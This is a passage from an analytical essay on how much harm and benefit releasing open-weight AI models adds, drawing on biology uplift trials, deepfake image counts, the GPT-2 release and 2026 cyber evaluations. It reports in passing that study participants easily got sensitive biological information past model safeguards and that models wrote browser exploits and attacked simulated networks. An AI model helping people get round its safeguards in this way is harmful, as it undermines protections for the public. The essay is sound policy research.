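Because the team did not retrain the competing models, the tests probably overstated what gpt-oss added. Other limitations could have made the tests understate the danger. The team may not have found the best training method, and most of the tests used harmless problems as stand-ins for the difficult steps in making a weapon. The tests also did not measure how easy each model was to run, which might matter more to an attacker than a small difference in scores. OpenAI was also assessing its own product, although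 SecureBio's results broadly agreed with OpenAI's.

The same standard applies to the benefits. If other open models could do most of what gpt-oss did in biology, honest biologists also gained little from its biological knowledge. The case for releasing it then depends on other benefits, such as its abilities in other fields or the cost of running it.

Answering questions on a computer is also very different from doing an experiment. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues therefore ran a trial in a laboratory in Massachusetts (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the usual safety filters switched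 off.

The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks resembled the steps needed to build a virus from a known genetic sequence, and the virus they worked with was harmless. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but nobody taught them the procedures, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

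Only 4 of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The models seemed to help with parts of the work. About 69% of the people with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. They also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. Combining the evidence from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

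The models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. The effect was much larger for work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models of the time were apparently much better at helping people work out what to do than at helping them do it.

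For OpenAI's comparison with o3, Wallace and colleagues used a version that did not refuse, on the assumption that a determined attacker could trick the public version into helping. This assumption seems to have been realistic, since 89.6% of the participants in Zhang's study had little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the safeguards. If better filters stopped attackers from getting such help from hosted models, an open model with the same abilities would add more risk.

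The laboratory trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, they estimate they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Most importantly, the participants used models from mid-2025, so the results cannot show how much a novice would gain from the much more capable models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate.

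The two teams also assumed very different attackers. OpenAI's attacker was rich and knew how to train models, while Hong's participants had a well-equipped laboratory but hardly knew how to use it. Neither study measured what a trained biologist with a modest budget would gain. Such a person might gain more than a novice because they are better at noticing when a model is wrong. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, James Zhang (2026) recommends that researchers describe the attacker before they begin testing, including the attacker's technical skills, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Otherwise, people may assume that a reassuring result for one kind of attacker applies to all of them.

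Some defences would work whichever model an attacker used. For instance, companies that make custom DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. But Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well most such measures work against threats that involve AI, so a developer should be careful about relying on them.

### Sexual images made without consent

The evidence on image generators is more direct, because researchers can count what people have made with them. The threat comes mainly from individuals and online groups who make sexual images of celebrities or people they know. Kapoor and colleagues note that people were doing this long before open image generators existed, first with Photoshop and then with face-swapping programs. By 2020, a single automated account on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. The main defence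 was to remove the images from websites, and one non-profit helped to coordinate the removals.

Kapoor and colleagues nevertheless judged that open models added considerable risk. Anyone could fine-tune one on photographs of a particular person and share the result, which others could then use without special skill. Only developers of closed models could enforce limits on requests for images of that person.

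In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found 34,439 of these versions labelled "Celebrity" by their uploaders on Civitai, a website for sharing image models. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. The researchers looked more closely at about 2,000 models of identifiable people and found that 96% depicted women. Making one could take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. Many of the models' descriptions hint that they are meant for making sexual images, though not all of the models produce such images.

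The number of new celebrity models jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released an open image generator called Flux. Flux improved on the quality of earlier open models and was cheaper to adapt. Anyone who treated Stable Diffusion, which had already been available for two years, as a full substitute would have overlooked these advantages and expected Flux to add little harm. The timing doesn't prove that Flux caused the increase. Some people may also have been remaking models they already had for Stable Diffusion, in which case the number of models would have grown faster than the harm.

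In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) counted 24,105 fake sexual images on one board of the anonymous forum 4chan over 41 days in early 2026, or nearly 600 a day. About 56% showed people who were not celebrities. Earlier studies had put that figure at only 4.7%, but at least one of the websites they covered allowed only celebrities, so the real change may be smaller. Even so, ordinary people are now much easier to target, because a single photograph can be enough.

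Open models produced much of this material. Cui and colleagues used a commercial detection program to trace 42.4% of the fully generated images to Stable Diffusion and its larger successor SDXL, and 66.5% of the videos to Wan, an open-weight model. These figures depend on the detector's accuracy. The researchers also checked a sample of only 200 videos, found that more than 98% were fake, and counted all 8,203 as fake.

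Defence is difficult because image generators can run on an ordinary laptop or even a phone. Kapoor and colleagues considered it unrealistic to stop the spread of general models, but thought websites could crack down on versions made for this kind of abuse. Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?* also favours acting against the websites that distribute the images over restricting the release of models.

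More recent evidence shows how hard such a crackdown is. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, found 23,947 image models on eight websites that were designed for uses the major model-sharing sites prohibit or restrict. This total includes multiple versions and copies, and covers much more than sexual fakes. Only 935 openly offered likenesses of real people, while more than a third involved copyright or trademark infringement. About 12% of the models were still available through an archive after their original websites had banned them. The day after Civitai tightened its rules in April 2025, many models appeared on the archive. Cui and colleagues saw the same pattern on 4chan. Almost all the sexual models shared there came from a single archive, and 63% of those were still available even though the original websites had deleted them at least once.

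Hosted access does not automatically prevent the harm either. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that people used Grok, xAI's hosted system, to make 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. That is more than 270,000 a day, although "sexualised" covers milder images than most of those on 4chan. Microsoft, in contrast, quickly fixed its hosted generator after people used it to make nude images of the singer Taylor Swift, according to Princeton Engineering. The harm that open weights add therefore depends partly on how well the developer would have policed a hosted service. If it would have policed the service badly, open weights might add little harm at first, but the developer could still improve a hosted service later.

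The benefits of releasing Stable Diffusion, like those of gpt-oss, should also be measured by what the release adds. Among the fairly popular versions of Stable Diffusion that Hawkins and colleagues examined, 7.3% were meant to imitate real people and 3.7% openly offered sexual content. Most had other purposes. Many of their users could probably have used a hosted generator instead, especially one they could train on their own drawing style. The added benefit of open weights goes to people who could not, such as those who cannot afford the service or need to keep their pictures private.

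### Small additions and large totals

One objection to judging releases by their marginal risk is that small additions can build up. Suppose each new open model is 5% more useful to attackers than the best one before it. Every developer can truthfully say that its own release makes little difference, but after 15 releases attackers have a model about twice as useful as the one they started with. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of open releases could gradually reach the High level of risk, or an even higher one, without any single release looking like a big step.

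A developer is still responsible for its own earlier releases, even if a rival would soon have released a similar model. If a company publishes 15 models that together double the risk, it should compare the last one with what attackers would have had without the other 14.

A fixed limit on total risk would help with this problem. OpenAI used one when it checked whether gpt-oss could reach the High level, regardless of what other open models could do. However, a developer with such a limit will eventually reach it with a model only slightly more dangerous than those already available. Refusing to release that model will prevent little harm if other developers have no similar limit.

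Society may accept a risk because few people take it, and find the same risk unacceptable when millions do. This is a related objection to the common defense of open models that anyone can already learn the same things from a textbook. Learning biology from textbooks and teachers takes years, and most people who do it spend that time among colleagues who might notice if something was wrong. Someone who works alone and would never have finished a degree can learn biology from a language model.

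A simple calculation shows how a larger number of users can turn a benefit into a harm. Suppose that each user of a biology model does 1 unit of good but has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a disaster. The disaster would cost 50,000 units and wipe out the good that everyone else had done. If p is the chance that one user causes it, the expected value with n users is

n(1 − p)ⁿ − 50,000[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ].

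With 1,000 users, the model is worth about 490 units. With a million, a disaster is almost certain, and the expected result is a loss of about 50,000 units. A successful trial with 1,000 people therefore doesn't show that a release to everyone would be beneficial.

The result depends on the assumption that a disaster would destroy other people's gains. If each disaster did 50,000 units of harm but left those gains alone, every user would add half a unit on average, and a million users would add 500,000. Sexual fakes are closer to this second case. They do terrible harm to the people they depict, but they do not undo the good that other users of the same image generator have done. Doubling the number of users would probably about double both the harm and the good. Harm may grow faster than that if defences become overloaded. Kapoor and colleagues mention the danger that generated images of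 child abuse will overwhelm the police investigating such cases.

Releasing a model to more people can make it safer. If only a few people have a tool for finding software flaws, many of them may be attackers, whereas a wide release might let thousands of engineers use it to repair their own programs. It therefore makes sense to estimate benefits and harms for the number of people a release will actually reach, and the result won't always favour restriction.

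For biology, this means the laboratory trial provides only part of the estimate. Hong and colleagues measured how much language models improved each person's chance of success, but a release could also lead more people to try. If it tripled the number of attempts and made each one 1.4 times as likely to succeed, there would be 4.2 times as many successes. Neither their trial nor OpenAI's tests measured how many more people would try.

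## How soon others supply a withheld capability

An estimate of what a release adds stays accurate only until others can offer the same thing. Lead time (T in the earlier calculations) is the time between one developer having a capability and others obtaining a substitute.

A model can have several lead times. A rival company may match it within weeks but offer only hosted access, with safeguards of its own. An open-weight equivalent, which an attacker can run without safeguards, usually takes longer to appear. Outsiders tend to underestimate lead times because they count from a model's announcement, when the developer may already have had it for months.

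### Routes to a substitute

Developers often reach the same capability independently, because they read the same research and buy the same chips. About two weeks before OpenAI announced GPT-2, researchers at Google suggested that their related model might one day write long, realistic articles. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane quotes an OpenAI employee who saw this as a sign that others would soon start discussing such models, and who wanted OpenAI to frame the discussion first.

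Published methods help other researchers, who can skip many experiments that would have failed, reproduce a withheld capability faster. Even a demonstration can help them. In 2024, Microsoft described VALL-E 2, a system that imitates a person's voice from a three-second recording, and said it had no plans to release it. In *Import AI 377*, Clark expected others to offer the same capability soon anyway, because proof that something is possible sometimes does more to spread a technology than the original research does.

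In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and tasks, then trains its own model to produce similar answers. This requires access to the stronger model but not to its weights, so hosted access for everyone makes distillation possible, while complete withholding blocks it. In the summer of 2026, the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of using outputs from Anthropic's Fable to improve its own Kimi K3. Companies that object to distillation usually complain that it breaks their terms of service. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, they avoid arguing from copyright because lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers a model's weights.

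Theft or a leak gives somebody an exact copy, which reduces that person's lead time to zero. Stable Diffusion's weights leaked early, for example, although its developer was about to publish them. Finally, a rival may release its own model, and then even people who could not have built, distilled or stolen one can use it. Public estimates of lead time nearly always measure this last route because the others can happen in secret, so a government might have had a substitute long before the estimated date.

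### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and the largest version, with 1.5 billion weights, could write a page or more of fairly coherent prose. The company published a paper and a model about a twelfth of that size, but withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses OpenAI feared: misleading news, impersonation, and the mass production of abuse, spam and phishing messages.

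OpenAI employees told Shevlane that the decision to withhold the model was also partly symbolic. They expected later models to be more dangerous and wanted researchers to get used to caution before it was needed. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that other researchers could reproduce the model, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

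The company then released the larger versions in stages. Between stages, it looked for signs of misuse and gave four outside research groups access to the withheld models. The groups studied how readers respond to machine-written disinformation, how extremists might use the model, what biases it has, and how well software can detect its writing (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019). OpenAI also published about 250,000 samples from each version so that anyone could work on detection.

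Many researchers disliked the decision. Howard summarised academics' complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was seeking publicity. Packt Hub collected similar reactions from Twitter, including one from the researcher Anima Anandkumar, who accused the company of spreading fear and hindering science.

Both sides could cite GPT-2's test results. On one standard test of predicting text from Wikipedia, the model improved the best score only from 18.3 to 17.5 (lower is better). On another, which requires a model to use the context of a long passage, the score fell from 99 to 8.6. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, cited the second result in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. He expected somebody to publish a copy within a few months and admitted that governments and large companies, which had the most to gain from fake text, could build their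 own. He still supported withholding the model because it gave lawmakers some time, and because he wanted researchers to have this argument over a model whose dangers were limited.

Critics complained both that GPT-2 was hardly better than what researchers already had and that withholding it hurt research. These complaints weaken each other, because if the first is right, researchers lost little by not getting the model. Rowan Zellers, who led a project to build a similar model called Grover, had a more consistent objection. He thought attackers would eventually have such models, and that researchers needed to study them first to develop defences.

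### The copies

The table shows when models of roughly this kind became available in 2019.

| Month | Model | What outsiders could get |
|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-2, 124 million weights | Download |
| May | GPT-2, 355 million | Download |
| May | Grover, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI | Download of smaller versions and training code; the largest on request |
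| June | Connor Leahy's attempted copy of the full GPT-2 | Leahy decided not to publish it |
| August | GPT-2, 774 million | Download |
| August | OpenGPT-2, from two students at Brown University, 1.5 billion | Download |
| September | CTRL, from the software company Salesforce, 1.6 billion | Download |
| September | Largest version of Grover | Download |
| November | GPT-2, 1.5 billion | Download |

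Zellers's team built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, in only about two months. People in their tests rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans. Like OpenAI, the team kept the largest version of its model off the internet, but they sent it to researchers who asked by email. Zellers told Shevlane that he checked these researchers only by searching for their names on Google.

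Leahy was an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich. He spent about 200 hours on his copy of GPT-2 and used computing that he valued at $43,000, which Google gave him for free. In June he announced that he would publish the model unless somebody changed his mind. Jack Clark, who then ran OpenAI's policy team, explained to him how governments might use such a model for disinformation, but Leahy still leaned towards publishing. Buck Shlegeris, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, then told him that GPT-2 would probably do little harm, but that researchers should learn to respect one another's caution before somebody built a dangerous system. Leahy agreed at once and kept his model private.

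His decision had little practical effect, because the copy turned out to be weaker than even the smallest version OpenAI had released. Zellers thought that he had got nearly everything right, though, and could have succeeded with more money and another month. (A year later, Leahy helped to found EleutherAI, so he did not stay opposed to publishing models.)

The Brown students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published the first freely downloadable model close to the full GPT-2. On most tests it scored slightly below the original but above OpenAI's second-largest version. They too used free computing from Google, worth about $500,000, although Gokaslan said they had wasted most of it and that a patient person could have done the job for under $10,000. He said Google gave such help because it wanted researchers to publish work that depended on its chips. A chip supplier's commercial interests,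 as well as students' curiosity, therefore worked against OpenAI's effort to withhold GPT-2.

OpenAI noted in August that Hugging Face, a start-up that had built a chatbot on GPT-2, had decided not to release a large version. Shevlane estimates that a malicious person would have had to wait four to seven months to download a model similar to the full GPT-2. The four-month figure presumably reflects how easy it was to get Grover by email. Some critics had predicted a shorter delay. A professor at New York University had told reporters that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results in a month or two. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the spread of similar models contributed to the decision to release the full version in November.

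### Whether the model was harmless or the delay useless

Critics often cite GPT-2 as evidence that withholding a model is pointless. They may mean that the model was too weak to do much harm, or that copies appeared too quickly for the delay to matter. The first claim is about h in the formula and the second is about T, so a developer would draw very different lessons from them.

There is fairly good evidence that GPT-2 did little harm. Solaiman and colleagues monitored public forums where people had previously organised disinformation and abuse, and found no direct misuse of GPT-2. Some people discussed misusing it, but they seemed to know little about machine learning and were discussing it less by mid-May. This alone is weak evidence, because the full model was unavailable for most of the period and the restriction may have prevented misuse. But close equivalents were on the internet from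 August, and when OpenAI released its largest version in November, it had still not seen anybody write code for a spam or phishing tool. The monitoring could not rule out secret use by states or skilled criminals, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

In June 2024, Clark reviewed the predictions he had helped to make. He wrote that every misuse OpenAI had listed eventually happened, but mostly with far better models and much later than the company had expected. He also thought the effects had been less serious than it had feared. OpenAI had imagined attackers with skills and money like its own, but few existed. Misuse became common only after companies offered simple interfaces that anyone could use. In his view, the most disruptive use so far had been filling the internet with low-quality text to make money, which OpenAI had not listed.

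The claim that delaying the largest version of GPT-2 was useless has less support. Even a delay of four to seven months can be valuable if a model is dangerous enough. This one prevented little harm because the model posed little danger. If the model was mostly beneficial, the delay was a small loss, because programmers and writers were already using the smaller versions to complete code, correct grammar and write games, and could have done more with the largest.

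Clark also argues that nobody can control a technology whose price falls as fast as GPT-2's did. He estimates that training the model cost about $50,000 in 2019 and would have cost about $250 by 2024. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, puts the later cost at about $20. By Clark's figures, the cost halved roughly every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $50 million to copy would take about six and a half years to become as cheap as GPT-2 was in 2019. Falling costs make permanent restriction unrealistic, but a delay of a few months or years could still be useful. For an expensive model, the more immediate question is whether another large company will publish a similar one.

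He also suspects that OpenAI shortened the lead time by withholding the model, because others wanted to prove it wrong. Shevlane's interviews partly support this. Leahy said that the mystery around GPT-2 had made copying it more attractive, and the Brown students titled their announcement "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too". But researchers and companies that sold chips had strong reasons to publish large language models anyway. OpenAI's secrecy probably encouraged some copying, but most of the competition would have existed without it.

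### GPT-3 and DALL-E 2

Others took much longer to match GPT-3. OpenAI described it in May 2020, when EleutherAI was relying on an estimate that imitators were about six months behind at best. EleutherAI released its own model, much smaller than GPT-3, in February 2022. Meta offered researchers a model of GPT-3's full size in May 2022, and two months later BigScience, an international research collaboration, published the weights of another, BLOOM. Hosted access came sooner. The Israeli company AI21 launched a model of similar size in August 2021 and let anyone try it for free. OpenAI's lead was therefore about 15 months for hosted use and about two years for weights.

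OpenAI had published many of GPT-3's technical settings, but not its training code. By a rough estimate, knowing the settings saved a replicator about 8% of the computing cost, or $440,000 (plausibly 1% to 20%). Published training code would probably have saved EleutherAI about two months (plausibly one to six) and Meta only about two weeks. The lack of a large, ready-made collection of text may have delayed EleutherAI by another month. These figures are guesses, but even together, the missing code and text explain only a small part of a delay of nearly two years.

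Most of the rest was presumably due to money, chips and experienced engineers. If $440,000 was 8% of the cost, the computing for one copy came to about $5.5 million, roughly a hundred times what GPT-2 had cost. At that price, a student with a helpful contact at Google could no longer make a copy. The difference between EleutherAI and Meta also shows that publishing code helps inexperienced developers most and that a large company loses little time without it.

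The image generator DALL-E 2 had a lead time closer to GPT-2's. OpenAI announced it in April 2022 and gradually let people in from a waiting list, with filters on what they could request. In August, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion. Researchers in Munich and Heidelberg had described Stable Diffusion's main method, which greatly reduces the computing needed to generate an image, in December 2021, before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, so OpenAI could not have prevented Stable Diffusion by keeping more of its own work secret.

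This case is better evidence than GPT-2 for the view that withholding fails. The harm was real, since people went on to make sexual images with Stable Diffusion, and OpenAI's caution delayed it by less than five months. The company was right to worry about misuse, but another developer could also make it possible.

### How far open models trail in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tried to measure lead times in cybersecurity directly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, compares open-weight and closed models on the same tasks. For each open-weight model, the researchers looked for the earliest closed model that had done about as well and counted the months between the two releases.

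Each model had five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen of the tasks suited a technically minded person with little security experience, and eight required an expert with at least ten years of it. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models of February, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier.

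The researchers also tested whether models could carry out a long attack without help. In a simulation called The Last Ones, a model starts with access to a company's network and has to complete 32 steps across about 20 computers, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a less capable Claude model seven months older.

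From these results, AISI estimates that open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. They were also cheaper to use. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. Somebody with a fixed budget could therefore give the open model more attempts, which might make up for some of its lower ability.

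The estimate has several limitations. The simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not mean that a model could break into a well-protected company. AISI tested only a few of these networks and puts more trust in the narrow tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

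Other measurements put the general gap in a similar range, but the choice of tests makes a big difference:

- Epoch AI, a research organisation, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index of general capability.
- The non-profit Mozilla put it at about 4.4 months, using the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.
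- CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.
- *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones.

Developers can prepare a model for a test they have already seen, which may explain why open models do better on public tests. If so, the private tests are a better guide to how well a substitute would do on new work. Mozilla's figures also come with a warning against extrapolation. It calculated that the length of task a model can handle doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in less than a year, which seems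 unlikely while many of their developers are still following the leaders' work. (Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described the report as partly advocacy.)

Not everyone who downloads an open model can run it. Tom's Hardware reports that the files for Kimi K3 are about 1.56 terabytes and that the model needs at least eight of Nvidia's most powerful chips. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the leading closed model, while the best open model of any size was a few points behind. The lead time is much longer than four months for someone who has to run the model on a single chip.

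The gap also changes from week to week. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports an analysis by the engineer Sebastian Raschka, who compared the date each major open model's weights came out with the release date of the first closed model to score as well. Most open models were two to six months behind. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, it equalled Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. By 3 December no open model had scored higher, so the gap had grown to 93 days. AISI and Raschka both measure the lag on the day an open model comes out, when the gap is smallest.

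### Why a sudden jump is different

In April 2026, before AISI published its estimate, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in cybersecurity that the institute had seen. AISI warns against adding four to seven months to that date and expecting open models to match them between August and November, because its results can't be used to predict whether open models will make the same jumps.

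One reason is that a lag can be measured only after somebody has caught up. In July, the two April models were about three months old and no open model had matched them, so they could not contribute to the estimate. AISI's July figures would have been the same even if open models were going to need two years to match those two.

The size of a jump in capability also affects how long others take to match it. Epoch AI's average gap of four months corresponded to 8 points on its index, or about 2 points a month. Suppose open models keep improving at that speed and a closed model suddenly gains an extra 12 points. It would then be 20 points ahead, and open models would need ten months to reach its level instead of four. But if the jump came from a new idea that others can quickly work out, they may make a similar jump and catch up in the usual time. A jump that depends on scarce chips or private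 data might take even longer than ten months to match.

Competitors sometimes match a large advance within months. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, was its first model to work through a problem at length before answering, and it was a major improvement in mathematics and programming. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025) notes that DeepSeek released R1, an open model of the same kind, only four months later (130 days by Raschka's count). OpenAI had not explained how it trained o1, but it had shown that the approach worked.

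Matching the April 2026 models in cybersecurity has been harder. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 in July, shortly before TechInformed reported that Moonshot had released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how they gave the model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages and asked it to write exploits. Kimi K3 scored 32%, better than GLM-5.2's 24% but far below the leading American models, which averaged 76%. Those models ran code of their choice, the most serious result an exploit can have, in about 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

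It came closer in The Last Ones, where it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. A substitute that works one time in ten may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, at least against an unmonitored network.

On Raschka's general index, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why it did so much worse at writing exploits. If Moonshot trained it on answers from Anthropic's public models, it would have learned general programming but little about advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block most answers on that subject. The institutes had switched those filters off when they tested the American models. This explanation is plausible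 but unproven, since it assumes that Moonshot did train on those answers, as it has been accused of doing. Moonshot may also have put less effort into security tasks. If the explanation is right, filters on a hosted model can delay competitors in acquiring dangerous abilities even while they copy the rest.

By the autumn, open models had narrowed the gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3 could work out how to attack flaws in Firefox from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. It produced working exploits for six releases of the browser at roughly $1,000 each. An open model could therefore produce complete browser exploits about six months after the jump. This does not show that open models had caught up with those of April, because working from a published fix is easier than discovering an unknown flaw, and the test differed from the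 one the institutes gave Kimi K3.

Moonshot removed material about hacking from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said that it did not want to publish weights that would extend what any model can do in cyberattacks. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. These scores cannot be compared with the institutes' results, but the gap shows that Moonshot already had a more dangerous model than the one it released. The lead time for open weights therefore depended on what the company chose to release as well as what it could build. Another developer with a model as good as the unfiltered version could end that lead time in a day by publishing it.

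## Which attackers and defenders a restriction delays

A single figure for lead time can hide large differences between the people a restriction affects. Suppose a company withholds a model for finding software flaws. Nine amateur hackers wait a year for a substitute, while a well-funded criminal group waits only a month. The average wait is about eleven months, but if the criminal group does most of the damage, the restriction prevents very little. It may also leave a small hospital's security team without the model for the whole year. A developer therefore has to estimate the delay for each group separately and ask what each would have done with the model in that time.

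### What attackers and defenders need

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists the factors that decide whether publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. The same factors apply to releasing a model. Attackers gain from a release only if they would not otherwise have developed the capability themselves or obtained it from other attackers. They must also notice the release, understand it and have whatever else the attack requires.

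The people who gain most therefore have enough skill to use the release but not enough to do without it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the Goldilocks zone. Its width depends on what the developer publishes. An idea that only a few scientists could have had helps even strong attackers, while a finished hacking tool helps people with almost no skill. Model weights matter most to people who could not have paid to train the model.

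Likewise, a release helps defenders only if they do not already have the capability and are able to use it. For the release to protect anyone, somebody must also work on a solution, an effective one must exist, and the people at risk must adopt it. Software flaws usually meet these conditions. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users.

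Other weaknesses are much harder to remove. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building. Nuclear technology is an even clearer case, since knowing how to design a uranium-enrichment centrifuge does not help anyone build better bunkers to protect against an attack.

Shevlane and Dafoe expected much AI misuse to exploit weaknesses in people and society. They cited criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The trick worked because people recognise one another by voice, a useful habit that a software patch can't change. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would worsen security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

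Leading models have since become very good at finding software flaws, so some AI misuse now falls in the area where defence is easiest. Even there, a patch protects only those who install it. The NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity agency, predicted in 2025 that AI would increase attacks on systems that lacked the latest security fixes. According to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, most successful attacks in 2026 still relied on known flaws, weak passwords or tricking people, and organisations can change weak passwords without an advanced model.

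Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out the argument that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. That is a sensible way to set a rule for a field, but a developer predicting the effects of its own decision must consider whether a rival's release would reach the same attackers.

They also warn against considering only the most capable attackers, which EleutherAI did with GPT-3, because many other attackers lack the skill and computing power to build their own model.

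### How much a release adds for each group

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, puts these factors into a mathematical model of welfare, meaning total benefit minus total harm. In the model, a developer already has an AI system that is useful for both attack and defence. If the developer restricts it, sophisticated attackers (S) can look for a substitute, and so can a large, scattered population of defenders (D), such as volunteers who maintain free software. Commey treats opportunistic attackers (O) separately.

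Under restriction, the sophisticated attackers obtain a substitute at a random time, with a rate of λ_S per year, and the defenders with a rate of λ_D. A rate of 2 means an average wait of six months, and a rate of 0.5 means two years. The rates for independent routes to a substitute add up. For example, rates of 0.2 for theft, 0.3 for independent development and 0.5 for a rival's release total 1, which means an average wait of one year.

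To find the chance that a group is still waiting after t years, divide the period into n short steps. In each step, the group has a chance of about λt/n of obtaining a substitute. The chance that it gets through all of them without one is (1 − λt/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−λt) as the steps become shorter. If the developer releases the model immediately, the group has it for certain. The release therefore raises the chance of having the capability at time t from 1 − e^(−λt) to 1, an increase of e^(−λt). If the capability is worth q units to the group, the release adds

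q × e^(−λt).

The table applies this formula one year after the decision. The second and third cases are Commey's own.

| Case | λ_S | λ_D | Usefulness to attackers | Usefulness to defenders | Added for attackers | Added for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers find substitutes faster | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.135 | 0.607 |
| Defenders find substitutes faster | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.223 |
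| Attackers are faster, but the model is more useful to them | 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 0.677 | 0.607 |

In the first case, most sophisticated attackers would have had a substitute within the year even without a release, while most defenders would still have been waiting for one. Restriction therefore delays the defenders it is meant to protect, and release adds more than four times as much for them as for attackers.

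In the second case, attackers are the ones who would wait longer, five years on average compared with eight months for defenders, so release adds about 3.7 times as much for attackers as for defenders. This could happen if a rival sold a similar hosted model to legitimate companies and was good at keeping criminals out.

In the third case, attackers again find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but each attacker gets five times as much use out of the model as each defender. That is just enough for the release to help attackers more, since the break-even point is about 4.5 times. After two years, however, the release adds only 0.09 for attackers and 0.37 for defenders, so someone who looked only at that date would miss the attackers' advantage during the first year.

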